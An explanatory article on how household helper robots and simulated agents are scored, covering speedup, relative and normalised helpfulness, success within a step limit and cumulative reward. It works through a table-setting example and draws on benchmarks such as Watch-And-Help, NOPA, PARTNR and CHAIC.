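# Scoring household helpers: speedup, success, reward, and when help hurts

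## What does it mean to score a household helper?

An embodied helper is a robot, or a simulated agent in a virtual home, that acts in the same rooms as a person and tries to make that person's task easier. It might fetch plates, open cupboards or carry groceries to the fridge. To compare such helpers, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of household tasks and scoring rules. Much of the testing takes place in simulated apartments, where a program usually controls the simulated person, though in some studies a real person does.

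The example throughout is a person who wants the dinner table set for two. She needs two plates, two forks and two water glasses, all of which start elsewhere in the apartment. Alone, she takes 100 steps. A step is one tick of the simulator, in which each agent takes at most one action, such as grabbing a fork, opening a cabinet or walking at most one metre. If the table is ready after 80 steps with a helper, the helper appears to have saved her 20 steps.

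All the scores are based on that subtraction. *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration* (Freedman et al., 2020) defines a robot's helpfulness as the cost of the task for the human alone minus its cost for the human and robot together. The cost can be steps, seconds, or the miles a delivery driver covers, though household benchmarks mostly count steps. A robot that stands still scores zero, and so does one that fetches spaghetti while the person bakes a pie. A robot that keeps dropping the flour can score below zero.

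### The run without the helper

Setting the table took 80 steps on the evening when the helper was there. The person did not also set it alone that evening, so the 100 steps can only be an estimate of how long that would have taken, even if they were counted on another occasion. Doctors likewise can only estimate, from other patients or other times, how a treated patient's illness would have gone without the drug. A helper's score therefore depends on this estimate, called the *solo baseline*, which is the number of steps the task takes when the person works alone.

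In simulation this estimate can be close, because the researcher can reset the apartment to the same starting state and have the program do the job with no helper, and the program remembers nothing of earlier runs. But the program makes some of its choices by random sampling, so two solo runs from the same starting point can differ in length. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2021) ran each test task in their *Watch-And-Help* benchmark five times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

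Speedup is harder to measure with real people because they can't be reset. Someone who has set the table once knows where the forks are and will be quicker the second time, with or without a helper, so the solo baseline has to come from other people. Puig and colleagues had six people do 30 tasks alone, with two people doing each task, and used the mean of the two as the baseline. They then recruited 12 people to do the same tasks with helpers. Each task therefore has one baseline, whoever is being helped. This baseline is rather fragile. If one of the two solo players loses 30 steps in the wrong room, the baseline for that task rises by 15 steps, which makes any helper look better on it. Averaging over 30 tasks smooths out some of this, but a score on a single task isn't very reliable.

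Other groups have set up the comparison differently. *Demonstrating HumanTHOR* (2024) compares people who had a robot assistant with a control group who had none. The human study in *Habitat 3.0* (2023), a simulator for people and robots who share a home, includes working alone as one of three conditions. When no one knows how the person would have done the task alone, Freedman and colleagues assume that she would have done it in the best possible way, which gives a lower bound on the help. This cautious assumption can make a useful helper look harmful. Suppose the shortest possible solo plan for the table is 85 steps, the person would really have taken 100, and she takes 90 with the helper. The helper has saved her 10 steps, but the estimate is that it has added 5.

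The time a person takes alone can be measured in more than one way. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models to guess what a person is trying to do, defines solo time in simulation as the time taken with the helper present but standing still. In its study with real people, the baseline is one person with no assistance. The two baselines could differ, since a motionless robot could block a doorway, but the difference is probably small.

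### Goals, episodes and the simulated partner

One attempt at a task, from the starting state to the end, is an *episode*. It ends when the goal holds or when the *step limit* runs out, after which an unfinished episode counts as a failure. For a program to detect the first of these, the goal has to be something it can check, and the usual solution is a list of object placements with counts. The table for two looks like this:

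`ON(plate, dinnertable): 2; ON(fork, dinnertable): 2; ON(waterglass, dinnertable): 2`

Each entry names a kind of object rather than a particular one, so any two plates will do. Goals in *Watch-And-Help* have between two and eight such entries. Puig and colleagues draw the entries from 30 types and five activities: setting the table, putting away groceries, preparing a simple meal, washing dishes, and reading with a snack. Nearly all the entries are placements, but the reading activity adds two about the person, who must be holding the book and sitting on the sofa.

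This makes success easy to check. The list does not include who put the plate on the table or where on the table it is, so two plates, two forks and two glasses crowded together at one end count as a finished job.

These benchmarks also use a *simulated partner*, a program that plays the person being helped. It knows the goal but not where things are. The partner that Puig and colleagues built sees only objects that are in its room and not inside closed containers. At the start, it treats every possible location of an unseen object as equally likely. At each step it updates those beliefs and samples one arrangement of the apartment that fits them. It then looks for a good order of subgoals, such as putting a plate on the table and then a fork, using Monte Carlo tree search. This method tries many possible continuations and favours those that turn out well. The partner works backwards from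 the first subgoal to an action it can take now, takes that action, and plans again. If the helper has put down one of the required plates in the meantime, the new plan includes one fewer plate.

Unlike people, a planner like this can repeat a hundred tasks as many times as needed for every helper being tested. Puig and colleagues checked in two ways whether it behaves like a person. On the 30 tasks that people also did alone, the people needed slightly fewer steps than the program, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Eight other people watched replays and rated how humanlike the character's behavior was on a scale of 1 to 5. The program averaged 3.38 and the real people 3.72, again with no significant difference (p = 0.19). Samples of this size could easily miss a modest gap, and the program did slightly worse in both comparisons. Some raters noted that the humans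 did not look for objects in unlikely places, while the program sometimes searched the rooms in an odd order. A partner that wastes steps when it is alone leaves more for a helper to save, so helpers' scores with this program may be a little high.

### Watch-And-Help

The 2021 benchmark has two stages. In the Watch stage, the helper sees one demonstration of the simulated partner setting a table alone in an apartment. The helper isn't told the goal, so it has to infer from the demonstration how many plates and forks to place, and on which piece of furniture.

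Puig and colleagues trained a model for this that estimates a count for each of the 30 placement types. On the first test set it reached a precision of 0.85 (the share of its inferred placements that were right) and a recall of 0.96 (the share of the true placements that it found). It more often added a placement, such as a plate for a third guest who is not coming, than missed one. Seeing the task done helped more than seeing only the result, since precision fell to 0.79 and recall to 0.75 when the model had only the last observation of the demonstration.

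Next, in the Help stage, the simulator places the helper and partner together in a different apartment, with the objects in new places. A helper that repeated the moves it had watched would walk to a cupboard that is no longer there, so only the goal is worth carrying over from the demonstration. Both agents act at the same time, each with its own partial view of the home. The episode succeeds as soon as every placement on the partner's list holds, and fails if that has not happened within 250 steps, a generous limit for the table that takes 100 steps alone.

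There are 1,011 training tasks and two test sets of 100 tasks each. The test goals are combinations that do not occur in training, and two of the seven apartments appear only in the Help stage of the tests. Each goal in the first test set belongs to a single activity, while each goal in the second combines two, such as putting groceries in the fridge and washing dishes. The model is much worse at inferring goals in the second set, where precision drops to 0.68 and recall to 0.64. Puig and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the model saw only one activity at a time in training.

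A wrong list matters a lot here because the helper forms it in the Watch stage and then acts on it throughout the Help stage. Puig and colleagues also tested a capable helper with a randomly chosen goal, and it often undid what the partner had achieved. They concluded that a helper should revise its guess while it works, for example when the partner corrects something the helper has just done.

### Online Watch-And-Help

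Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) took up that suggestion in *NOPA* and removed the demonstration. In their Online Watch-And-Help benchmark, the helper and partner start the task together, and the helper has to infer the goal from the partner's actions while there is still work left to help with.

The goals again come from five kinds of task, and the helper is not told which kind it is facing. A table-setting goal calls for equal numbers of plates, forks and glasses, between one and three of each. The glasses may be for water or wine, and the table may be the kitchen table or the coffee table, which makes 12 possible goals, including the table for two. Loading the dishwasher involves three to seven objects in any mixture of four kinds, which makes 315 possible goals, and stocking the fridge has as many. There are also 18 possible goals for preparing a meal and one for getting snacks, so the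 helper starts with 661 possible goals in total.

An episode that Puig and colleagues describe shows how quickly a helper can narrow down the possible goals. The partner's task is to set the kitchen table for three. At step 2 the partner is walking towards the dishwasher, and the helper drops the goals that involve apples and salmon because neither is in the dishwasher. At step 8 the partner grabs a fork. The helper infers with high confidence that the partner is setting a table for at least one, and at the next step it makes its first move by going to fetch a plate. By step 10 the partner is heading to the kitchen table, which settles the location, but the number of guests becomes clear only later.

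A helper can be useful without knowing everything. In the example of the table for two, once the person is holding two forks, she can't be setting a table for one, but she could still be setting one for three. She will want at least two plates in either case, so a helper that doesn't know which table she has in mind can bring her two plates instead of guessing. The planner in *NOPA* does this.

Helping online adds the difficulty of timing. *MindZero* points out that a helper that infers the goal late has little left to contribute, while one that commits early to a wrong goal can incur a large penalty when it later has to switch. In the original benchmark, the helper watched the person before the clock started, so watching didn't affect its score. Online, the helper loses time for helping while it works out what the person wants, which lowers its score.

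The test set has 100 episodes in two apartments that do not appear in training, again with a limit of 250 steps, and the 2023 results are averages over three runs. They are not directly comparable with the 2021 results because the 2023 version has no demonstration and lets both agents see the state of the whole home. In 2021 the partner had to search for things, so a helper could save it time just by opening a cabinet and revealing the wine. The 2023 version has still become a standard test, and *MindZero* was using it as late as 2026.

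### Three scores and two questions

Researchers summarize these episodes with three numbers. *Speedup* compares the number of steps the task takes with the helper against the solo baseline. The *success rate* is the share of episodes that reach the goal within the step limit. *Cumulative reward* combines speed and success by giving credit for reaching the goal and subtracting a small penalty for each step. Only speedup includes a comparison with the solo run. A 90% success rate isn't evidence of help unless we know how often the person succeeds alone, so Puig and colleagues report the partner's results without a helper alongside all the others.

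A helper can score below zero in the comparison with the solo run, even though the person is free to ignore it. *PARTNR* (2024), another benchmark for people and robots in simulated homes, reports that people paired with a helper run by a large language model were slower than people working alone. So the first question is when and how help can hurt.

The scores also leave out how the work was divided and whether the person got what she wanted. Suppose again that the table for two is ready after 80 steps instead of 100. The score is the same whether the person carried one fork while the helper did the rest, or carried nearly everything herself and had to keep walking around the robot. It is also the same if she wanted the other glasses.

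## How is speedup calculated, and what does a value of it mean?

The table for two that was ready after 80 steps instead of 100 gets a speedup of 0.25. In *Watch-And-Help*, Puig and colleagues take the length of the episode when the person works alone, divide it by the length when she has the helper, and subtract one:

`S = L_alone / L_help - 1`

Dividing 100 by 80 gives 1.25, and subtracting one leaves a speedup of 0.25. Because of the subtraction, a helper that makes no difference scores 0 instead of 1. The original formula is written slightly differently. Puig and colleagues call the person Alice and the helper Bob, and their denominator is a length for Bob, but their explanation makes clear that they mean the length of the episode when both are working.

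A speedup of 1 means the task takes half as long with the helper, 3 means a quarter as long, and -0.5 means twice as long. The number of steps with the helper is the solo number divided by 1 + S, where S is the speedup. A speedup of 0.25 therefore saves a fifth of the time, not a quarter.

The lowest possible speedup is -1, which no finished task reaches. If the person needed 1,000 steps with the helper instead of 100 without, the speedup would be -0.9, and at 10,000 steps it would be -0.99. A step limit raises this floor, and raises it more for longer tasks. Under the 250-step limit in *Watch-And-Help*, a task that takes 100 steps alone can't score below -0.6, and one that takes 200 steps alone can't score below -0.2.

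The formula sets no upper limit on speedup, so the scale is lopsided. Halving the time raises the score by 1, while doubling it lowers the score by only 0.5. Saving ten steps also raises speedup more when the task is already going quickly. With a baseline of 100 steps, going from 100 steps to 90 raises speedup by 0.11, and going from 60 to 50 raises it by 0.33.

### Steps saved, and the share they make up

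Freedman and colleagues' helpfulness score is the number of steps saved, which is 20 for the table for two. *Assistance Without Interruption* (2026), a benchmark for robots that help without interrupting the person's own work, also reports the average number of steps saved compared with a run in which the simulated human works alone. But this count is hard to compare across tasks of different sizes. Freedman and colleagues compare moving one large piece of furniture across a room with loading all the furniture in the room onto a truck. Twenty steps might be most of the first job but hardly noticeable in the second.

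They therefore define *relative helpfulness*, which divides the steps saved by the solo cost. For the table for two it is 20/100, or 0.2. The task with the helper takes 1/(1 + S) of the solo time, so the share saved is one minus that, which simplifies to:

`H_R = S / (1 + S)`

A speedup of 0.25 corresponds to a relative helpfulness of 0.2, a speedup of 1 corresponds to 0.5, and a speedup of -0.5 corresponds to -1. The conversion is exact only if both scores use the same solo time. Freedman and colleagues' formal definition uses the person's best possible solo plan, while Puig and colleagues use the time a solo run actually took.

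Relative helpfulness can't go above 1, which would mean that the task takes no time with the robot there. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a robot that already has a blueberry pie ready. Unlike speedup, relative helpfulness has no lower limit. A helper that makes the task take ten times as long scores -9 in relative helpfulness and -0.9 in speedup.

*Normalised helpfulness* divides the steps saved by the most that any helper could have saved. If setting the table takes 100 steps alone and the best possible team could do it in 60, a perfect helper would save 40, so a helper that saved 20 gets 0.5. Of the three measures, this is the fairest to a helper whose task leaves little room for help, but it requires working out the shortest plan for two agents.

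Freedman and colleagues could do that because their test world is tiny. In *Foodworld*, an agent makes a dish by stacking items in the right order, holding one item at a time. A blueberry pie, for example, is a pan, butter, dough, blueberries and sugar, from bottom to top. There are twelve items and utensils and six dishes. In the organised kitchen, nearly every item stands on its own. In the cluttered kitchen, the same items are in six piles of up to three, so an agent may have to move other things out of the way. All the agents are programs, and a search for the shortest plan gives the plan costs.

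| Dish and kitchen | Steps alone | Steps with robot | Steps saved | Relative helpfulness | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueberry pie, organised | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Blueberry pie, cluttered | 16 | 8 | 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sugar cookie, organised | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Sugar cookie, cluttered | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.67 |

The speedups are calculated from the published costs. The robot saves twice as many steps on the pie when the kitchen is cluttered, but its relative helpfulness rises only from 0.4 to 0.5 because the job also takes more steps. Relative helpfulness rises with clutter for every dish except the cake, which the robot's help shortens from 12 steps to 6 in either kitchen. The normalised score is 1 in all twelve cases because both agents follow the best joint plan.

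In another run, the robot had to work out which dish the human was making. It watched for two steps, recognised the pie and joined in, and the pie was still ready after six steps. Its normalised helpfulness was therefore 1, even though it only watched for a third of the episode. Watching does not lower the score if the helper would have had little to do in the meantime.

These scores are hard to use when the person can't do the task alone. Freedman and colleagues give such a task an infinite solo cost, so a robot that makes it possible has infinite helpfulness, and one that makes a feasible task impossible has a helpfulness of minus infinity. Neither value can go into an average. Du, Lyu and colleagues (2024) faced a similar problem in *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation*. Their benchmark, CHAIC, tests helpers for simulated people with physical limits, such as a wheelchair user whose way is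 blocked by furniture, and some of these people achieve almost nothing alone.

CHAIC counts the share of the wanted objects that reach their destination within a fixed time. Its *efficiency improvement* is the change in that share when the helper is there, divided by the larger of the two shares:

`EI = (share with helper - share alone) / larger of the two`

If the person alone delivers two objects out of ten and the pair delivers five, the efficiency improvement is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If the helper gets in the way and the count falls from five to two, the score is -0.6. The value always lies between -1 and 1. Doubling the amount delivered gives 0.5, and halving it gives -0.5. If we treat the amount delivered as a speed, this formula matches relative helpfulness when the helper is useful and speedup when it is harmful, so it uses each measure only where that measure is bounded.

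### The ceiling on speedup

If two equal workers divide a job perfectly, they finish in half the time and the speedup is 1. Most jobs don't divide perfectly. Suppose everything for the table is in a locked cupboard. The person needs 20 of her 100 steps to find the key and open it, and the helper can do nothing useful until she has. The two can then do the remaining 80 steps of work in 40, so the table is ready after 60 steps at the earliest, a speedup of at most 0.67.

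This result depends on the helper having to wait. If the 20 steps were for a task that only she can do but that holds no one up, such as writing place cards, the helper could carry plates in the meantime. She would do her 20 steps and 30 of the others while the helper did 50, and the table could be ready after 50 steps. Work that only the person can do lowers the ceiling on speedup by itself only if it makes up more than half of the job.

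This reasoning comes from parallel computing, where it is called Amdahl's law. If a share *f* of the solo work has to happen while the other worker waits, the speedup of two equal workers is at most (1 - f)/(1 + f). This limit is 0.67 when *f* is 0.2 and 0.33 when *f* is 0.5. The blueberry pie in the organised kitchen has the same ratio as the locked cupboard, 10 steps to 6. Ten actions divided evenly between two agents would take five steps. The sixth is presumably needed because the items have to go onto the stack in order, so one agent sometimes has to wait for the other.

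Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, adapt the law to *Overcooked-AI*, a game in which two cooks deliver soups as quickly as possible. They split the job into subtasks, such as taking an onion to the pot, and use walking distances to estimate each subtask's share of the total. They then work out how much a second cook could speed up each subtask, which may be not at all if there is only one pot or a narrow passage. To get the overall ratio, they divide each subtask's share by its own speedup ratio, add the results, and divide one by the sum. For the locked cupboard, the sum is 0.2/1 + 0.8/2 = 0.6, so the ratio is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Subtracting one gives a speedup of 0.67.

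Their formula assumes that switching between subtasks takes no time and that both cooks do every kind of subtask. When it gives a low value, Mieczkowski and colleagues argue that the cooks should specialise, for example with one bringing onions while the other fetches bowls and serves. A household helper that keeps to one side of a cramped kitchen might likewise do better than the formula predicts for two people who both walk back and forth, because any estimate of the maximum speedup depends on how the two share the work.

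In *NOPA*, Puig and colleagues report a speedup of 1.29, well above the ceiling of 1, for an oracle helper that knows the partner's true goal from the start. They use this helper to measure the best attainable performance. A single episode with that speedup would take 44 steps instead of 100, fewer than two equal workers would need if they divided the solo work perfectly. Puig and colleagues don't explain how this is possible, so the explanations that follow are conjecture.

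The most likely explanation for a speedup above 1 is that the solo runs contain wasted steps. The ceiling of 1 assumes that two agents together must do everything one agent did alone. But the simulated partner is a planner that considers a limited number of possible continuations, so it may take detours. When a helper takes over half the objects, the partner has fewer objects to plan for and may take fewer detours. If the partner's solo run takes 100 steps and the shortest possible run takes 85, two perfectly coordinated agents could finish in about 42.5 steps, a speedup of 1.35.

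Two agents in different places may also have less walking to do in total than one agent has alone. The helper might start next to the plates, so nobody has to make the partner's first long trip. Puig and colleagues also show an episode in which the helper hands an apple to the partner, who is already standing beside the fridge.

Averaging could also account for some of the excess. The published figure is a mean over 100 episodes and three runs. Speedup has no upper limit, so a few episodes with very high values could raise the mean above 1 even if the typical episode stayed below it.

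Two other explanations don't work. In the 2021 benchmark, a helper could save its partner a search by opening a cupboard, but in 2023 both agents see the whole home, so opening a cupboard reveals nothing. The step limit can only shorten solo runs that would have gone past 250 steps, which lowers speedup.

The oracle's score isn't a strict maximum, because a better planner with the same knowledge could beat the ordinary one it uses. It is still a more useful reference point than 1, as long as the comparison uses steps rather than speedups. A helper with half the oracle's speedup, about 0.65, saves 39% of the solo steps, while the oracle saves 56%. The helper therefore achieves about 70% of the oracle's saving, so calling it "half as good as the oracle" would understate its performance.

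### When averages disagree

Suppose the person would take 100 steps to set the table alone. On Monday the helper works well and she finishes in 50. On Tuesday it keeps getting in her way and she needs 200. Did the helper help overall?

| Score | Monday (50 steps) | Tuesday (200 steps) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps saved | 50 | -100 | -25 |
| Speedup | 1 | -0.5 | 0.25 |
| Relative helpfulness | 0.5 | -1 | -0.25 |
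| Log ratio | 0.69 | -0.69 | 0 |

For the same two evenings, the mean speedup is positive, the mean relative helpfulness is negative, and the mean log ratio (the natural logarithm of the ratio of solo steps to helped steps) is exactly zero. All three are calculated correctly.

I would look first at the person's total time. She spent 250 steps on two tables that would have taken her 200 alone, so the helper slowed her down overall. Mean relative helpfulness also shows a loss, and here it equals the 50 lost steps as a share of 200, but only because both tasks take equally long alone. When tasks differ in length, the mean gives a two-minute job the same weight as a half-hour one, so only the totals show how much time the person gained or lost.

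Mean speedup can be positive even when the helper slows the person down on average, because the time with the helper is in the denominator. A very quick episode can have a large speedup, while a very slow one can't fall below −1. If the person takes 100 steps to get the table ready alone, a helper that gets it ready in 80 steps every evening has a mean speedup of 0.25. So does one that takes 50 steps half the time and 200 the other half, although it adds 25 steps an evening on average.

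A helper that stands still can have a positive mean speedup. Suppose the person takes 80 steps on half of her evenings and 120 on the others, whatever the helper does, and the solo baseline is her average of 100. Her speedups are 0.25 and -0.17, which average to 0.04. This apparent benefit grows as her times vary more, so a small positive average over noisy episodes is weak evidence of help.

The log ratio isn't lopsided in this way, because doubling and halving the time change it by equal and opposite amounts. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), which tests AI agents on websites, uses it to measure how much altering a task slows people down, subtracting the logarithm of their median time on the original from that on the altered version. The log ratio is useful for measuring the factor by which a helper typically changes the time, but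 not how much time the person has lost, since it can be zero for someone who is 50 steps worse off.

The CHAIC benchmark has a mild form of the same problem. In the task with obstacles, the simulated person alone delivers only 7% of the objects. The oracle helper raises the share to 60%, and a helper that uses a large language model raises it to 42%. Yet the mean efficiency improvement is slightly lower for the oracle, at 0.87 against 0.89. Applying the formula to the average shares instead gives 0.88 for the oracle and 0.83 for the other helper. With only 12 test episodes per task, neither gap is strong evidence, but the ranking depends on whether one averages before or after dividing.

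No single average solves this, and a researcher who has the individual episodes doesn't need to choose one. The most direct measure is the paired difference, which is the number of steps saved in each task compared with the solo run of the same task. The researcher should report it with its total and the share of episodes with negative speedup. That share is zero for the helper that takes 80 steps every evening and half for the erratic one. Many people would refuse the erratic helper for that reason, even if its good evenings made up for the bad ones.

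A mean speedup also needs an interval, because a few episodes give only a rough estimate of the average. Ten evenings with the erratic helper, five good and five bad, have a mean speedup of 0.25 with a 95% interval from about -0.3 to 0.8. *Watch-And-Help* reports standard errors. In its second test set, where each goal combines two activities, the best helper that has to infer the goal had a speedup of 0.21 with a standard error of 0.04, which gives an interval from roughly 0.13 to 0.29. The mean is clearly above zero, but a fair number of tasks could still have taken longer with the helper. Freedman and colleagues suggest reporting the standard deviation of helpfulness alongside its expected value, which would reveal an erratic helper. All of these figures also depend on how the researcher counts episodes that nobody finished.

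### Whose solo time?

All of these scores need a solo time, and with real people that time depends on who is playing. In the human tests of *Watch-And-Help*, the solo baseline came from 60 runs by six people (Experiment 1), with tasks spread evenly over the five household activities. The players had a short tutorial, saw the exact goal, and were told to finish as fast as possible. They clicked on a visible object and picked an action such as "open" from a menu, or moved with the arrow keys.

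The baseline therefore depends partly on how well someone handles the menu. It also comes from people who are hurrying and know exactly what they are aiming for, whereas someone setting her own table on an ordinary evening may change her mind about the glasses or stop to answer the phone. This doesn't matter for the speedup as long as it affects the helped runs equally, and Puig and colleagues gave both groups the same controls, tutorial and instructions.

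Solo players may have had slightly more practice, though. Six people shared the sixty solo runs, an average of ten each, while the people with helpers did seven or eight runs each. If players get faster with practice, this would make the baseline a little too fast and the helpers' speedups a little too low. The effect is probably small, but it is hard to be sure because people usually learn a new interface fastest in their first few attempts.

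Practice on the same task is a bigger concern. The browser study distinguishes *cold* runs, in which a person does a task for the first time, from *warm* runs, in which the person already knows it. It uses the cold runs to find out whether people can solve the task on a first pass, and the warm runs, after cleaning, as the standard for efficiency. Suppose setting the table takes a person 100 steps cold and 85 warm when alone, and 80 cold and 70 warm with the helper. The speedup is 0.25 if both runs are cold and 0.21 if both are warm. But if the same person sets the table first alone and then with the helper, the solo run is cold and the helped run is warm, so the speedup is 0.43. In the opposite order, it is 0.06.

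A researcher can balance the order by having half of the participants start alone and the other half start with the helper. Using different people for the two conditions, as Puig and colleagues did, avoids order effects, but then differences in speed between players affect the score. If the two solo players for the table happened to average 85 steps instead of 100, a helped time of 80 would give a speedup of 0.06, and if they averaged 115, it would give 0.44.

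The human study in *NOPA* had even less data, with 40 trials over 10 episodes and four conditions, one of which was working alone. If Puig and colleagues divided the trials evenly, each episode's solo time comes from one run by one person.

Comparisons between helpers remain fairly reliable despite this noise, because all the helpers in a study share the baseline for a given task. The sign of a score is less reliable, especially when the score is close to zero. A study with few solo runs is therefore better evidence about which helper is best than about whether any of them helped.

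### A helper that acts at random

A solo run shows what happens without a helper, but it is also useful to know what happens with one that doesn't know what it is doing. *Watch-And-Help* (Puig et al.) includes a helper that takes a random action at each step. Over the 100 tasks of the first test set, a paired test found no significant difference between the simulated partner's performance with this helper and its performance alone (t(99) = -1.38, p = 0.17).

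Puig and colleagues explain that random actions sometimes speed the task up because the helper opens containers. If it opens a cabinet, the partner may see the wine glass inside, or see that it isn't there and look elsewhere. The result is still a little surprising, since such a helper can also get in the way by carrying off a plate the partner was about to pick up or by standing in a doorway.

With a p-value of 0.17 and a difference 1.38 times its standard error, random help could still have a modest effect that a larger test would detect. Still, a small positive speedup in this benchmark may not reflect any understanding of the person's goal. One of Puig and colleagues' trained helpers, in which a learned model chose both the subgoals and the individual actions, did no better than the random one. It usually picked up the right object but then failed to put it in the right place.

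So it makes sense to compare a helper with the random helper as well as with the solo run. Opened containers help only if the partner doesn't know where things are. In a real home, an open cabinet might help a guest who is setting the table, but not someone who has lived there for years.

### Compared with the best possible team

Comparing against the solo run shows whether the person was better off with the helper, but not how much better off she could have been. In *PARTNR*, people paired with a helper that uses a large language model took about 1.1 times as many steps as one person alone, and 1.5 times as many as two people together. The speedup is therefore -0.09 against the solo run and -0.33 against the human pair. Dividing 1.5 by 1.1 suggests that adding a second person brought a speedup of about 0.36. This is a rough estimate from averages, but it is well short of the 1 that a perfect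 division of labour would give, and it may be a more realistic target.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, does not use a solo run. An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a human and an assistant share the same reward, but only the human knows what she wants. In the paper's version, the two play many rounds. In each round, the human has a preference and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, then takes its own action. Both get a reward between 0 and 1.

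Their measure, *assistance regret*, is the total reward that the best possible pair of strategies would have earned over the same rounds, minus the reward that the human and the assistant actually earned. The human's strategy is a rule for which action to take given each preference, and the assistant's is a rule for how to respond to each action. The best pair is chosen in hindsight, knowing which preferences came up, and both rules stay fixed over all the rounds.

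Suppose that over 100 evenings the person wants water glasses on 70 and wine glasses on 30. She can begin with either the forks or the plates, and the helper then fetches one kind of glass. The reward each evening is 1 if the glasses are right and 0 if they are wrong. If she always begins with the forks, the helper can't tell from watching her which glasses she wants, so it does best by bringing water glasses every time, for a total reward of 70. If she instead began with the forks when she wanted water glasses and the plates when she wanted wine glasses, and the helper knew this, the total would be 100. The assistance regret of always beginning with the forks is therefore 100 − 70 = 30.

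The helper in this example did as well as it could with what it saw. The loss comes from the lack of a shared code, which is partly up to the person, and regret measures the loss for the pair. Regret is therefore stricter than the oracle comparison in one respect. The oracle comparison assumes that the helper knows the goal and the person acts as before, while regret compares the pair with the best possible pair, in which the person also acts so as to be understood.

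A pair can be much faster than the person alone and still have a large regret, because a better pair would have been faster still. A pair with no regret may also have almost no speedup, if the task leaves nothing for a helper to do. Normalised helpfulness takes both comparisons into account by dividing the pair's saving over the solo run by the saving the best team would have made.

The best pair is very hard to compute. With ten possible preferences and five actions each for the person and the assistant, there are about 30 billion pairs of strategies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to earn more than a fraction 1 - 1/e, about 63%, of the best pair's reward, unless a widely held assumption in the theory of computation is false. They therefore multiply the best pair's reward by that fraction before subtracting. In the dinner table example,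 this lowers the standard from 100 to about 63, so the pair that always ends up with water glasses passes with a reward of 70.

For this weaker standard they give algorithms whose shortfall grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Ignoring smaller terms, halving the guaranteed average takes 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the two players agree on a code beforehand. The guarantee covers both players and assumes the human picks her actions with a learning algorithm that works out what the best pair would do. Someone who just wants her table set is unlikely to do that, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to her.

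## What do success within a step limit and cumulative reward add?

Speedup divides the steps a task takes without the helper by the steps it takes with the helper, so it only works for tasks that get finished. Suppose the helper keeps carrying the forks back to the kitchen, and the table for two still isn't ready when the simulator stops the episode at step 250. The table might have been ready at step 260, at step 2,000 or never, so the speedup can't be calculated.

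The *success rate*, the share of episodes that reach the goal within the step limit, includes these episodes. It doesn't otherwise account for timing, so a table ready at step 40 counts the same as one ready at step 249.

The success rate also depends on the step limit the researcher sets, so it means little unless we also know that limit. Say the person takes 100 steps alone and 80 with the helper. With a limit of 250 steps, the success rate is 100% either way, and the helper seems to add nothing. With a limit of 90 steps, it is 0% alone and 100% with the helper, although the step counts have not changed.

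The limit can even change what the simulated partner does. In the CHAIC benchmark, Du and colleagues stop an episode after 3,000 frames of simulation, or 1,500 when the job is loading furniture onto a truck, and their simulated person follows rules that depend on the time left. If more than half the time is left and she has no container, she prefers picking one up to picking up the objects themselves. If less than a quarter is left, she takes any wanted object she is carrying straight to its destination. These rules make sense for someone with a deadline, but most people putting away groceries don't have one.

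### What the limit hides

To average speedup across episodes, a researcher has to decide how to score failures. Leaving them out means that a helper that makes every difficult episode fail is scored only on the easy ones. The researcher can instead score each failure as -1, as if the task would never have finished, or use the step limit as the episode's length.

Puig and colleagues do not say which of these they did in the *Watch-And-Help* paper, its appendices, or the instructions published with their code. They define speedup as a ratio of episode lengths, and a failed episode lasts 250 steps, so the most natural reading is that they entered 250.

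On that reading, the lowest possible speedup for a task rises with its solo time, from -0.6 at 100 steps to -0.2 at 200. For a task that takes 240 steps alone, the lowest is -0.04, so a helper that makes the task impossible looks almost harmless. The limit therefore hides the most harm on long tasks, which usually leave the most for a helper to do.

Suppose the partner alone finishes every task in 200 steps. On half of the tasks, the helper works perfectly and the pair finishes in 100 steps. On the other half, it blocks the partner until the episode ends. The speedups are 1 and -0.2, so the mean is 0.4, which looks like a good helper even though the success rate drops from 100% to 50%.

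The limit can also make help look smaller than it was. A task that would take 400 steps alone is counted as taking 250. If the pair finishes it in 200 steps, the recorded speedup is 0.25 instead of 1. If the pair also runs out of steps, the recorded speedup is 0, whether the helper was close to finishing or had spent the whole episode undoing the partner's work.

### The price of a failure

Cumulative reward puts success and speed into one number. In *Watch-And-Help*, an episode earns one point when it reaches the goal and loses 0.004 points for every step it uses:

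`success at step T: R = 1 - 0.004 × T`

`failure: R = -0.004 × 250 = -1`

The table that is ready after 80 steps earns 0.68. A goal that already held at the start would earn 1, and one reached at step 250, the last permitted step, earns 0. An episode that needs 251 steps fails and gets -1, a full point less.

The charge of 0.004 is one divided by 250, which is why a full episode costs exactly one point. It also means that the average reward over a set of episodes has a simple form:

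`mean reward = success rate - (mean episode length / 250)`

Here a failed episode has a length of 250, so the mean reward contains no information beyond the success rate and the average length. It weights one percentage point of success the same as a 2.5-step reduction in average episode length.

A failed episode scores -1, the same as a success at step 500 would, since 1 - 0.004 × 500 = -1. A helper that fails when it could have finished in 80 steps loses as much reward as it would by wasting 420 steps in other episodes. Ranking helpers by cumulative reward gives the same order as ranking them by average steps, with each failure counted as 500 steps, twice the limit.

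Puig and colleagues chose this rate, and the only reason they give is that they wanted a score that accounts for both success and speedup. It conveniently puts scores on a scale from -1 to 1. But nobody asked people how many steps of their time they would give up to avoid a table that isn't fully set, and the answer would surely be different for a dinner party than for loading a dishwasher.

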